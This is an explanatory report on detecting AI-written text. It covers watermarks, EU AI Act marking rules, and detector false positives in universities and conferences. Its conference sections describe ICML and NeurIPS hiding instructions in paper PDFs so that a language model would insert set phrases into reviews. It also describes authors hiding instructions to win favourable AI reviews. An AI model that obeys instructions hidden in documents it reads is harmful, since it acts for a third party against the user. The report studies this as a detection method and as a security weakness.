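An operator could watermark code more strongly, but the program might then stop working. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) tried marking only the places where the model had several plausible options, which avoids most of the damage. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text's quality-preserving setting on two models. They found that it made no measurable difference to one model's programs and lowered the share of correct programs from the other by three percentage points. A watermark check probably won't help a programming instructor much,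 and the same goes for essays made up mostly of formulas or fixed definitions.

### What EU law requires

A watermark check can't detect text from a model that doesn't add a watermark. If 40 of 100 AI-written essays come from such models, even a perfect check can catch only 60. Companies also had a commercial reason not to be the first to add one. In an April 2023 survey reported by the *Wall Street Journal* and quoted in Willison (2024), nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. OpenAI had a working prototype but did not release it.

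The EU's AI Act removes part of this problem by applying the same duty to every provider in the EU market. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) explain in *Watermarking* that the law requires marks to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art. A provider can therefore comply by using a watermark that a determined evader can remove.

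The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and came into force on July 27, gave some providers more time. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply, while newer ones had to comply immediately. Both deadlines have passed.

A code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary, though the Act's duties are mandatory. For companies that sign, the Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. The code accepts watermarking as one way to mark text and commits signatories to providing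 a means of detection.

The Act has a separate labeling duty for people and organizations that publish AI text on matters of public interest. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* notes that the duty doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Neither duty requires students to declare that they used AI in an essay, which is still a matter for the university's rules.

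### Who marks text now, and who can check

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of it worldwide, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks. Six of the older ones may not mark text reliably if the user changes certain settings for how the model picks words.

OpenAI has taken a narrower approach to marking text under the Act, which it announced on October 5, 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo reports that OpenAI planned to add the watermark for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks, and that businesses building on its models can switch it on anywhere. The watermark isn't a global default, so an American university can't expect to find it in its students' ChatGPT essays.

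Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have also signed the code, which is a promise to mark output but doesn't show that their text already carries a watermark. The European Commission's list of signatories, last updated on November 18, doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. These companies still have to obey the Act if they offer their systems in the EU. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

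Access to the detectors is also limited. Anthropic's is in private preview, though educational organizations are among those that can apply. OpenAI restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organizations because it can miss watermarks and produce false positives. Each company has its own key, and no shared service checks for every company's watermark.

Without the key, it's hard even to establish that a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) had Claude models complete sentences ending in a 40-digit number by choosing one of four fruits. If a model has a watermark, changing the last digit should shift its choice in the same direction however the sentence begins. In September 2026, the average share choosing the favorite fruit varied by 57 percentage points between digits for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said had a watermark. It varied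 by only 12 points for Sonnet 5 and 7 points for Haiku 4.5, which had none at the time.

That looked like a watermark, but Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others. Under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand, this made the result inconclusive. An unmarked model from another company also varied by 59 points. In November, after Anthropic had added Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 to its list, Desyatirikov repeated the test with the same prompts. Sonnet 5's figure had risen to 47 points, in a pattern much like Fable's, which is fairly strong evidence of a watermark. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear sign of one, and Desyatirikov couldn't explain why.

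## What happened when conferences hid instructions in papers to catch AI-written reviews?

A conference can detect AI text without OpenAI's or Anthropic's key by planting its own signal. In early 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used a language model after agreeing not to.

ICML had two rules for reviewers. One banned language models altogether. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. No reviewer who had asked for the permissive rule was assigned the ban.

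As Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organizers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF where a language model would read it but a person wouldn't see it. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review. The organizers drew each paper's two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, then searched the reviews for them. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden instruction.

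The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total, by 506 people under the ban. Of them, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review other papers because they had submitted their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers because the check had flagged more than half of their reviews. Some reviewers wrote to the organizers to admit what they had done, which is informal evidence that the flags were right.

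### Why chance can't explain a match

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). As with a model operator's watermark, the false positive rate can be calculated without assumptions about how people write. Here the organizers choose the phrases at random and without regard to the review, so an honest reviewer can match them only by luck.

Suppose an honest review contains k phrases from the dictionary. The chance that the organizers drew two of those for this paper is the number of pairs in the review divided by the number of pairs in the dictionary:

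chance of a false match = C(k, 2) ÷ C(170,000, 2)

C(k, 2) is the number of pairs that k phrases can form, which equals k × (k − 1) ÷ 2. The phrases in the dictionary can form about 14.4 billion pairs.

| Dictionary phrases in the review | Pairs | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 14.4 billion |
| 10 | 45 | 1 in 321 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1 in 2.9 million |

Even a tiny error rate per review can add up over a whole conference, so Rao and colleagues limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of wrongly flagging at least one of the reviews checked. ICML checked about 53,000 reviews under the ban. If each contained eight dictionary phrases, the family-wise error rate would be at most 53,000 × 28 ÷ 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 10,000, the same figure the organizers calculated. If all of those reviews were honest, a style detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%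 would wrongly flag about 53 of them.

The guarantee is only useful if the dictionary is large. Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of hidden request, each with a single item to include: a made-up citation such as "Following Baker et al. (2008)", a fixed opening for the review, and a rare technical term. They mixed 100 AI reviews containing the requested item with 10,022 real reviews from 2021, and set the family-wise error rate at 1%. The third column here follows from their averages:

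| Request | Possible versions | False matches expected by chance | AI reviews caught | Still there after another model paraphrased the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 109,989 | 0.003 | 100% | 94–100% |
| Opening | 1,200 | 0.1 | 6% | 0% |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 46 | 0% | 81–95% |

Nearly every real review contained at least one of the 1,000 technical terms, so a match was very weak evidence. To stay within the 1% limit, the test had to set aside so many reviews and terms that it caught nothing. It didn't have to set any aside when it used citations. None of the three wrongly flagged a real review at this limit, and the same was true for 28,028 reviews from 2024.

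A match shows that a language model read the paper's PDF and that some of its output ended up in the review. It doesn't show that the model wrote the whole review, and Agarwal and colleagues say only that the reviewer used a model at some point. That was enough to establish a violation under a total ban. Under the permissive rule, the same match could come from a reviewer who had asked a model to explain the paper and polish some notes, and ICML took no action on those matches. The total ban also meant that no one had to decide how much AI text is too much, a question that makes style detectors hard to score on mixed texts.

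### How many violations the check missed

The calculation above says nothing about the detection rate. A check that flagged no reviews at all would have a perfect family-wise error rate.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote that the check was easy to get around, especially once people knew about it, and that it had been public knowledge for almost the entire review period. They thought it might catch only some of the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and pastes the answer into the review. The model might also ignore the hidden instruction, though in tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time.

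*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate what the check missed. Five of its authors were ICML organizers studying their own conference. After the reviews were in, the team surveyed reviewers anonymously, leaving out those the check had caught. They also ran samples of reviews through Pangram. The Pangram figures below are for reviewers who were willing to work under either rule and were randomly assigned to one by ICML.

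| | Under the ban | Under the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram rated as AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The ban covered about 63% of ICML's 17,886 reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, and the check caught 506 of them. If 22.5% of the rest had also used a model, about 2,400 more people would have broken the ban, and the check would have caught about one offender in six.

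This is a rough estimate. Only a small share of reviewers answered the survey, and 41% of those who did had won ICML's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this barely changed the result. Some people probably don't admit to breaking a rule even in an anonymous survey, and the Pangram figure suggests that the real number of violations was higher. But Pangram makes mistakes too, and it counts reviews rather than reviewers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

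The check also could not have caught many of the violations it missed, because it worked only when a reviewer gave the model the paper. Among all the surveyed reviewers who used a model, the most common use was polishing text they had written themselves, which doesn't require the paper. The ban covered this too, but most people would consider it less serious than having a model write the review.

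The permissive rule let reviewers give papers to a model, as long as the service met ICML's privacy conditions. Nearly all of them used one, and 16.2% admitted that it drafted an outline or parts of the review, which the rule prohibited. But only 2.9% of their reviews contained both phrases. So the check seems to miss most AI use, even among people who have little reason to hide it.

The number of flags per person is also low. ICML's reviewers wrote about five reviews each. If someone had pasted in a model's answers for all five, and the instruction worked 80% of the time, the check would have had about a 94% chance of flagging at least three. But it flagged more than half of the reviews for only one in ten of the people it caught. The others may have pasted in a model's answers for only some of their reviews, or edited the phrases out of the rest, perhaps without knowing what they were.

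ICML assigned these reviewers to the rules at random, so the ban probably caused the difference of about 13 percentage points in the Pangram ratings. It's impossible to tell whether those who complied were keeping their word or were afraid of getting caught.

Several people in the survey praised the check but called it "already obsolete", arguing that both reviewers and newer models could get around it. They may be right about the models. Hidden instructions are a known security problem, since an attacker can use them to make someone else's AI misbehave, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they are putting a vulnerability to good use. If AI companies fix it, the check will stop working even if no reviewer tries to evade it. When Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for hidden text, it found the citation instruction in about 19% of papers, though in some of those cases it still followed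 the instruction. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones may well detect such instructions more often.

### NeurIPS and the dispute over trust

NeurIPS hid instructions in its papers a few months later. NeurIPS (2026) forbids main-track reviewers to share submissions with any language model it hasn't approved. It also set up an experiment in which some consenting reviewers could use an approved model inside the reviewing website, which logged all their prompts and the model's answers. Respondents to the ICML survey often proposed such a system. A log shows how a reviewer used the approved model, which a hidden phrase can't do, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer also used another model.

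Reviewers soon found the hidden instructions and discussed them on social media. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, noticed one after converting a paper to another file format. Assuming the authors had put it there, he recommended rejecting the paper. He withdrew the recommendation after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and seeing a Reddit discussion of them.

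Auer's first guess was reasonable, because authors do hide instructions in papers to get favorable reviews from AI. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that some of these instructions have appeared in published papers. A reviewer who finds a hidden instruction can't easily tell whether it came from the authors or the conference.

Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it was replying to every reviewer who reported an instruction and asking them not to penalize the paper. That reply helps only when a reviewer reports the instruction. The family-wise error rate covers only honest reviewers whom the check wrongly flags, so it leaves out honest authors whom a reviewer wrongly suspects.

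Auer mainly objects that a trap "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on" by treating reviewers as suspects. The University of Kentucky objects to teachers hiding instructions in assignments for much the same reason. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, calls hidden instructions a "poor mechanism" that won't solve the bigger problems of peer review. She says people blame reviewers too much because reviewers are the most visible part of the process.

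Nihar Shah, who co-invented the method and led the effort at ICML, replied that it was "viable and feasible" and had caught hundreds of people. He said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI reviews without any effort. He shared the method with NeurIPS.

Shah is not a neutral judge of his own method's popularity, but the ICML results support part of his case. Authors also have to trust reviewers, and more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted breaking a rule they had agreed to. Auer's objection would be stronger if the check often flagged innocent reviewers, which ICML's version almost certainly didn't. But he is right that even an accurate trap can make honest reviewers feel distrusted, and nobody seems to have measured how many of them will now refuse to review.

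It's less clear whether the NeurIPS version has the same guarantee. The Transmitter gives "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper" as examples of the phrases, and an honest reviewer could easily write either. Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. If the phrases were the same too, one Reddit post could reveal them to everyone, and the calculation for randomly drawn phrases wouldn't apply. NeurIPS may have combined several phrases or varied them in ways Atito's five papers didn't show. The committee declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the check less effective.

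NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published how many reviews its instructions caught. The number would be especially interesting because ICML had announced its rejections in March, so NeurIPS reviewers had more warning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and official records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* and found much better evidence of what conferences have done about AI than of how people adapted. If NeurIPS caught far fewer people than ICML, repeating ICML's anonymous survey would help show whether reviewers had stopped using AI or had only stopped pasting in its answers unread.

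## What do false positives cost, and who bears them?

ICML's organizers could calculate in advance how rarely they would accuse an honest reviewer, which a university using an AI-text detector can't do. Some detectors have wrongly flagged very few human texts in recent tests, but the share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how many people cheat and how many of them the detector still catches.

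### How evasion makes a flag less reliable

Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Of all the texts it checks, the detector correctly flags a share of b × d and wrongly flags a share of f × (1 − b). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + f × (1 − b))

Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, 3% of them written by AI against the rules, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 90% of the offending essays at first, but only 30% after humanizers spread.

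| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 270 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| Innocent essays flagged | 97 of 9,700 | 97 of 9,700 |
| Precision | 74% | 48% |

The detector flags innocent students at the same rate as before, but about half of its flags are now wrong, up from a quarter. A disciplinary panel used to the earlier accuracy won't notice the change, because the reports look the same.

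The ratio of correct to wrongful flags is (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (d ÷ f), so cutting the detection rate to a third lowers this ratio as much as tripling the false positive rate. The example may be too pessimistic. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision after evasion would still be 90%. If 30% of the essays broke the rules instead of 3%, precision would be 93% even with the original detector. Universities rarely know either figure for their own students.

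A student's risk of being wrongly flagged also grows with each piece of work checked. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) cites a calculation by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that assumes Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 is correct. If a detector checks all 500 pieces of work a student submits over four years, the chance of at least one wrongful flag is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 1,000 pieces, it is almost 10%.

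Five hundred essays seems like a lot for one student, even counting weekly homework. A student who wrote 40 would have only a 0.4% risk of being wrongly flagged at least once, but the risk would be 33% if the false positive rate were 1%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a detector keeps misclassifying the same students' writing because of their style, it will wrongly flag fewer students, but some of them repeatedly. Requarth has since corrected the article for understating Pangram's accuracy on fully AI-generated text, which doesn't affect the arithmetic.

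### Washington State's two figures

Davis estimated 1,485 wrongful flags in one semester at Washington State by taking 1% of all the assessments checked, which assumes that humans wrote all of them. If AI had written a tenth of them, the estimate would fall to 1,337. The false positive rate is a bigger uncertainty, because Davis gives Turnitin's own claim as 1% to 2%, and 2% would double the estimate. Davis doesn't say how many of these flags led to an accusation, and many may not have.

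The other figure is from a hearing board, where a third of cases about AI use ended in "not responsible" because there was no evidence beyond a detector's result. This is better evidence of how instructors used the detector than of how often it was wrong. The board didn't establish that these students had written their own work, and some may well have used AI. The figure would also leave out any innocent student who accepted a penalty without a hearing.

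Some faculty objected on similar grounds. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the Faculty Senate's forum, points out that the university already prohibited instructors from relying on a detector alone. The post argues that much of the case for cancellation is based on this prohibited use, whereas some instructors had responded to a flag by comparing the essay with the student's earlier writing. It also asks what data supported the claim that student distress was growing. The published response cites complaints from students who felt unfairly accused, but gives no numbers.

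Davis names six other research universities that have banned the software in misconduct cases, including Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington. Aformeziem, in *Catching the wrong students*, adds Curtin University in Australia, which stopped using AI detection in January 2026. By October, AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) described a national trend in the US. In the University of Waterloo's own tests, Turnitin more than once rated human writing as 100% AI. The university also mentioned the price. Prices vary, but Undark (2025) reports that the California State University system paid an extra $163,000 for AI detection in 2025, bringing its Turnitin total to more than $1.1 million.

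Detector vendors' terms leave responsibility for a wrong accusation with the customer. According to Requarth, Turnitin warns in its documentation against using a score as the only basis for action against a student. Originality.ai's terms forbid using its output about a person for any purpose with a legal or material effect, including decisions in education. The University of Texas at Austin has warned its faculty that anyone who buys a detector on a personal credit card may be personally liable for damages.

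### Writers in a second language

In 2023 a team led by Weixin Liang ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same fifth of the TOEFL essays. These had especially low perplexity, meaning their words were easy to predict, probably because people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary.

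The two groups differed in age and task as well as native language, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap came from language. The test also used detectors from 2023, but Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, still presents the 61% as evidence against detectors without mentioning the date.

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no sign of the same bias in Czech. It tested a simple classifier based on word counts, a fine-tuned language model and a commercial detector. The simple classifier wrongly flagged 8.7% of essays by non-native writers and 6.2% of essays by native children, a difference small enough to be chance. Czech has complicated word endings, so learners make more grammatical errors, which raise perplexity by more than a limited vocabulary lowers it.

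However, the English bias may remain. Al Ali and colleagues measured the 2023 essays with a newer language model, and the Chinese students' essays were still more predictable than the Americans'. A detector that relies heavily on perplexity would probably still treat the two groups differently. The simple Czech classifier's errors depended much more on the kind of text than on the writer's native language, since it wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT.

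Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared manuscripts by non-native writers of English with versions that native speakers had edited. They had 135,389 such pairs from Wordvice, an editing company where one of them works. They ran 13 free detectors on them, and these are some of the false positive rates for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022:

| Detector | Original manuscripts | After human editing |
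|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |

Editing lowered MAGE's rate but raised Fast-DetectGPT's, which suggests that these detectors don't simply penalize non-native English. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so they couldn't measure the gap between native and non-native speakers. They also used each detector with its default settings, so a rate of 100% probably means that the detector's threshold doesn't suit academic English. An institution could still choose one of these detectors without testing it first, and it could end up accusing everyone or no one depending on which it chose.

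Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, its recommended minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). This is the company's own result, but it is consistent with the difficulty detectors generally have with short texts. According to the same paper, the evidence that detectors misjudge autistic people's writing is so far anecdotal.

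Even a detector that is fair on unaided writing can cause more trouble for people writing in a second language, because they have more reason to get help. Aformeziem cites research in which international students in the UK used AI mainly to overcome language barriers and cope with unfamiliar academic conventions. In the Notre Dame test, Pangram flagged 80% of recent abstracts that a model had only polished. If a university allows polishing, flags like these would be wrong under its rules, and they would fall mostly on the students who needed the help.

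### Complaints to the ombudsman

Students in England and Wales can complain about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). In July 2025, the OIA published summaries of six complaints involving AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

One student explained to a misconduct panel that, as a non-native speaker of English, they had looked up synonyms on Google. Aformeziem reports that the panel recorded this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector was less reliable for students whose first language is not English.

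*AI and academic misconduct* (OIA, 2025) describes another international student who had to explain flagged coursework in an oral examination. The examiners found the student's understanding poor, and the university gave a mark of zero. The student replied that a lot of time had passed since submitting the work, and that Grammarly, a writing assistant, had seemed to be allowed. The OIA upheld the student's complaint in full. According to Aformeziem, the university hadn't shown the student the evidence before the examination.

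An autistic student received a zero for an essay that detection software had flagged, despite sending in details of its planning and notes. The university later reconsidered and cleared the student. The same software had flagged the student's earlier work, which the university had found was written by a human. We would expect this if a detector's errors fell repeatedly on the same people.

The OIA says it still receives few complaints about AI, but wrongful accusations may not be rare, since a student normally has to go through the university's own appeals first, and many would presumably rather take the lower mark. Not all the complaints were justified, either. In another of its cases, the OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted in an oral examination to using AI for a dissertation.

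### What the Newby ruling decided

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a university tutor. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. The professor marked the essay zero and reported a violation, and the university ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The penalty was mild, but a second offense could mean expulsion. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that Newby's parents hired a lawyer when they learned this.

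A judge annulled the finding in January 2026, nearly 15 months after Newby submitted the essay, and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. The judge gives several reasons in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026):

- The professor had later sent Newby an email that undermined the accusation. It encouraged him to contest the finding and said that the university's system seemed to treat students as responsible by default.
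- Adelphi hadn't let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, as its code of conduct required.
- The official who issued the finding also decided the appeal.
- That official ignored the results from two other detectors, which had rated the essay as human.

The court reviewed whether Adelphi had a rational basis for its decision and had followed its own rules. It didn't rule on Turnitin's accuracy, and CBS News wrongly reported that it had found that Newby didn't use AI. Newsday reports that Adelphi had defended the software as "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and said that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and ten years of full-time teaching experience.

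Adelphi should have considered the other two detectors' scores, but critics of AI detection can't consistently treat those scores as proof that the student didn't cheat while arguing that one detector's score can't prove he did. A university could satisfy most of the ruling by improving its appeals and keep using the same detector.

### Honest writers who change their prose

Most students never face a hearing, but many worry about being falsely accused. An employee of Studiosity, which sells study support to universities, cited the company's 2026 survey with YouGov in a comment on Aformeziem's article. In the survey, 75% of students who used AI were stressed about false accusations, as were 81% of the international students among them. The company has an interest in that result, and some of the worried students may have used AI in ways that broke the rules.

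Washington State's students couldn't check their own work beforehand, because Turnitin showed its AI report only to instructors. Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* describes a black market that profits from anxiety about being flagged. Professional writers have also begun screening their own work with Pangram, according to Requarth, so the company earns money from people who fear being flagged by it.

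Honest writers who try to make their work look more human may not succeed. In Park and colleagues' test, paying a native speaker to edit a manuscript made one detector less likely to flag it and another more likely. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the 2023 team significantly reduced wrongful flags on the Chinese students' essays by using ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary. A student who hadn't used AI could therefore have lowered the risk of an accusation by using it. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American students' essays increased wrongful flags. Nobody seems to have measured how many honest students rewrite their work to avoid being flagged, or how much worse it gets.

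### Red flags for biomedical papers

Researchers can face a similar problem even when nobody analyzes their prose. *Fake Publications in Biomedical Science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2023) proposed screening for paper-mill products with simple signs, such as a private email address and a hospital affiliation. In a test on 400 known fakes and 400 presumably genuine papers, a two-sign rule caught 86% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 44% of the others. If 3% of a journal's submissions came from mills, only about 6% of the papers flagged by this rule would be fakes.

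The 44% false-positive rate can't apply to biomedicine as a whole, because the method flagged only 28% of papers from 2020. The rate was higher in the test probably because the genuine papers had been chosen to resemble the fakes. But with error rates this high, the 28% is a poor estimate of how many papers are fake. Most of the wrongly flagged papers would be by hospital doctors whose employers don't give them an email account, because the method counts the lack of an institutional address against a paper.

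### The NeurIPS position papers

NeurIPS used a much better detector for its 2026 position-paper track, but gave most of the authors it rejected no appeal. The NeurIPS statement breaks down the 178 rejections:

| Pangram score | What else counted against the paper | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | Nothing | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected submission, or had submitted several papers alone with at least one above this score | 79 |
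| At least 50% | The author denied using AI or didn't declare it | 22 |

The organizers had reason to think Pangram rarely flags papers written entirely by people. They cite audits with a false positive rate below 0.1%. They also ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on similar subjects, held before ChatGPT was released, and none scored 50% or higher. Zero out of 159 is still compatible with a true rate of almost 2%, but it is good evidence that Pangram wasn't simply reacting to the style of position papers.

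There is much less evidence on permitted AI use. NeurIPS allowed copy-editing, so its organizers had GPT-5.5 edit passages of about 100 words from ten papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages edited in permitted ways. But a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of copy-edited passages would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. The Notre Dame result suggests that heavier polishing can produce high scores, and the NeurIPS organizers classed heavy copy-editing as borderline.

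The extra conditions are also weaker evidence than they look. If Pangram misjudges an author's style in one paper, it is likely to misjudge the next one too, so a second Pangram rejection adds little evidence. The third rule is worse because it treats a denial as evidence of dishonesty, which is valid only if the disputed score is right. If two papers each score 55%, an author who used AI and admits it goes on to review, while an author who wrote every word and truthfully denies using AI is rejected without appeal. Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* mentions circular reasoning among the objections that authors raised. Few authors can have been wrongly rejected this way, since scores of 50% seem to be rare for human papers.

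PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* reports that one rejected researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores of 24% to 69%. The researcher didn't claim that AI had written the papers. Under the third rule, a paper scoring 69% would have been rejected if its author denied using AI, though the researcher may not have used the same settings as the organizers.

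NeurIPS allowed appeals for another 123 submissions. By June 15, their authors had to identify three versions in the paper's history, one from before the AI edits, one from just after them, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance. NeurIPS said it might accept equivalent evidence, which would matter to authors who had used no AI and so had no before-and-after drafts to show. It doesn't seem to have published how many appeals succeeded, so outsiders can't use the appeals to estimate how often the flags were wrong.

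The organizers argued that the research community should not bear the burden of drawing finer distinctions between responsible and irresponsible use, and that authors who use AI extensively should keep records. This is reasonable for authors who knew the policy before they started writing, but harder to defend for someone who wrote a paper alone and saved only the last version.

### What the missed cases cost

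NeurIPS's main argument was that AI-written papers shift work onto reviewers, who must check claims the authors may not have checked. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, describes the opposite policy. In two months, Munger was asked to review three papers that seemed largely AI-generated. None of the authors had fully disclosed their AI use, though all three journals required it. The editors declined to act and told Munger to mention the concern in the review. Munger identified the papers by reading them, so some of these suspicions could be wrong too. But if they were right, a volunteer had to do work the authors had skipped.

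Universities may be missing far more cheating. Goldbach cites research that England's higher education regulator and Advance HE published in November 2026, based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. It concluded that a significant proportion of assessments are unsupervised, and that students can complete many of them to a high standard with AI and little engagement, sometimes in minutes. The research collected opinions and did not count cases of cheating, and Goldbach has a business in the field. Still, if the conclusion is even roughly right, some graduates lack skills that their degrees certify. Honest students are also harmed, without being told, when employers compare grades.

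Oral examinations and staged drafts would give universities better evidence, but Aformeziem concedes that they take more staff time per student. The extra time is a large part of why universities turned to detectors.

Many defenders of detectors, like the Washington State faculty, think a flag should start an inquiry but never decide its outcome. The numbers in the first example support this view. After evasion, the detector flagged 90 offending essays and 97 innocent ones. If an inquiry confirmed 80% of the offenders and cleared 90% of the innocent, 72 correct findings and about ten wrongful ones would remain, raising precision from 48% to 88%.

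This works only if the inquiry relies on other evidence. A second detector may make the same mistakes as the first, and an examiner who has seen a score of 100% may take a remark about synonyms as a confession. Davis also cites a study in which even experts wrongly judged 4% or more of human texts to be AI-written. Drafts, notes and an early conversation with the student about the essay are better evidence, because they can support the student's account as well as the accusation.

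Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, reject any use of detectors in education because nobody can verify their output and relying on it is unfair to the accused. The first objection rules out treating a score as proof, but it has less force against using the score to choose whom to talk to, provided that the talk does little harm to an innocent student. That was not so for a nursing student in Australia, whose university took six months to investigate a false accusation, as Çelebi (2025) reports in *How a university's AI witch hunt derailed a student's career*. Her transcript read "results withheld" in the meantime, and she lost a graduate nursing position.

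## When does a detection regime decay?

Evasion lowers a detector's detection rate and makes its remaining flags less trustworthy. How fast this happens depends largely on how many offenders find evasion worth the effort.

### When adapting pays

Suppose an offender gains V if nobody catches the offense and loses L if somebody does. The chance of getting caught is p without a disguise and q with one, and the disguise costs c in money and effort. On average, the offender can expect:

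- without a disguise: (1 − p)V − pL
- with a disguise: (1 − q)V − qL − c

The disguise pays when the second amount is larger, which means:

(p − q)(V + L) > c

V + L is the difference to the offender between getting away with the offense and getting caught. Getting caught here includes being punished, so p can be far below the detection rate. If a journal ignores its flags, p and q are both zero and a disguise gains the offender nothing.

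Suppose two students are considering handing in an AI-written essay, which would be worth $250 to one and $450 to the other. The university catches 30% of undisguised essays and 10% of those the student has rewritten by hand. Rewriting an essay takes $200 worth of work.

| Gain | Penalty | Payoff undisguised | Payoff disguised | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $500 | $25 | −$25 | Cheat undisguised |
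| $250 | $1,000 | −$125 | −$75 | Don't cheat |
| $450 | $500 | $165 | $155 | Cheat undisguised |
| $450 | $1,000 | $15 | $105 | Cheat disguised |

Doubling the penalty deters the first student but gives the second a reason to rewrite the essay. Cheating falls, but what remains is harder to detect. If a $20 humanizer worked as well as rewriting by hand, both students would cheat and use it, even with the heavier penalty.

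A paper mill can use one set of templates to disguise many papers, each worth about $3,000. Suppose a publisher's screening stops 30% of a mill's papers, and new templates would reduce this to 10%. If the mill loses the sale whenever a paper is stopped, the new templates are worth 0.2 × $3,000, or $600 per paper. If they cost $10,000 to develop, the mill recovers that cost after 17 papers.

The mill may not lose the sale, though, because it can send the paper to another journal. If the delay from a rejection costs the mill only $300, the templates save it $60 per paper and pay for themselves after 167 papers, which a large mill can easily produce.

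### What the theories add

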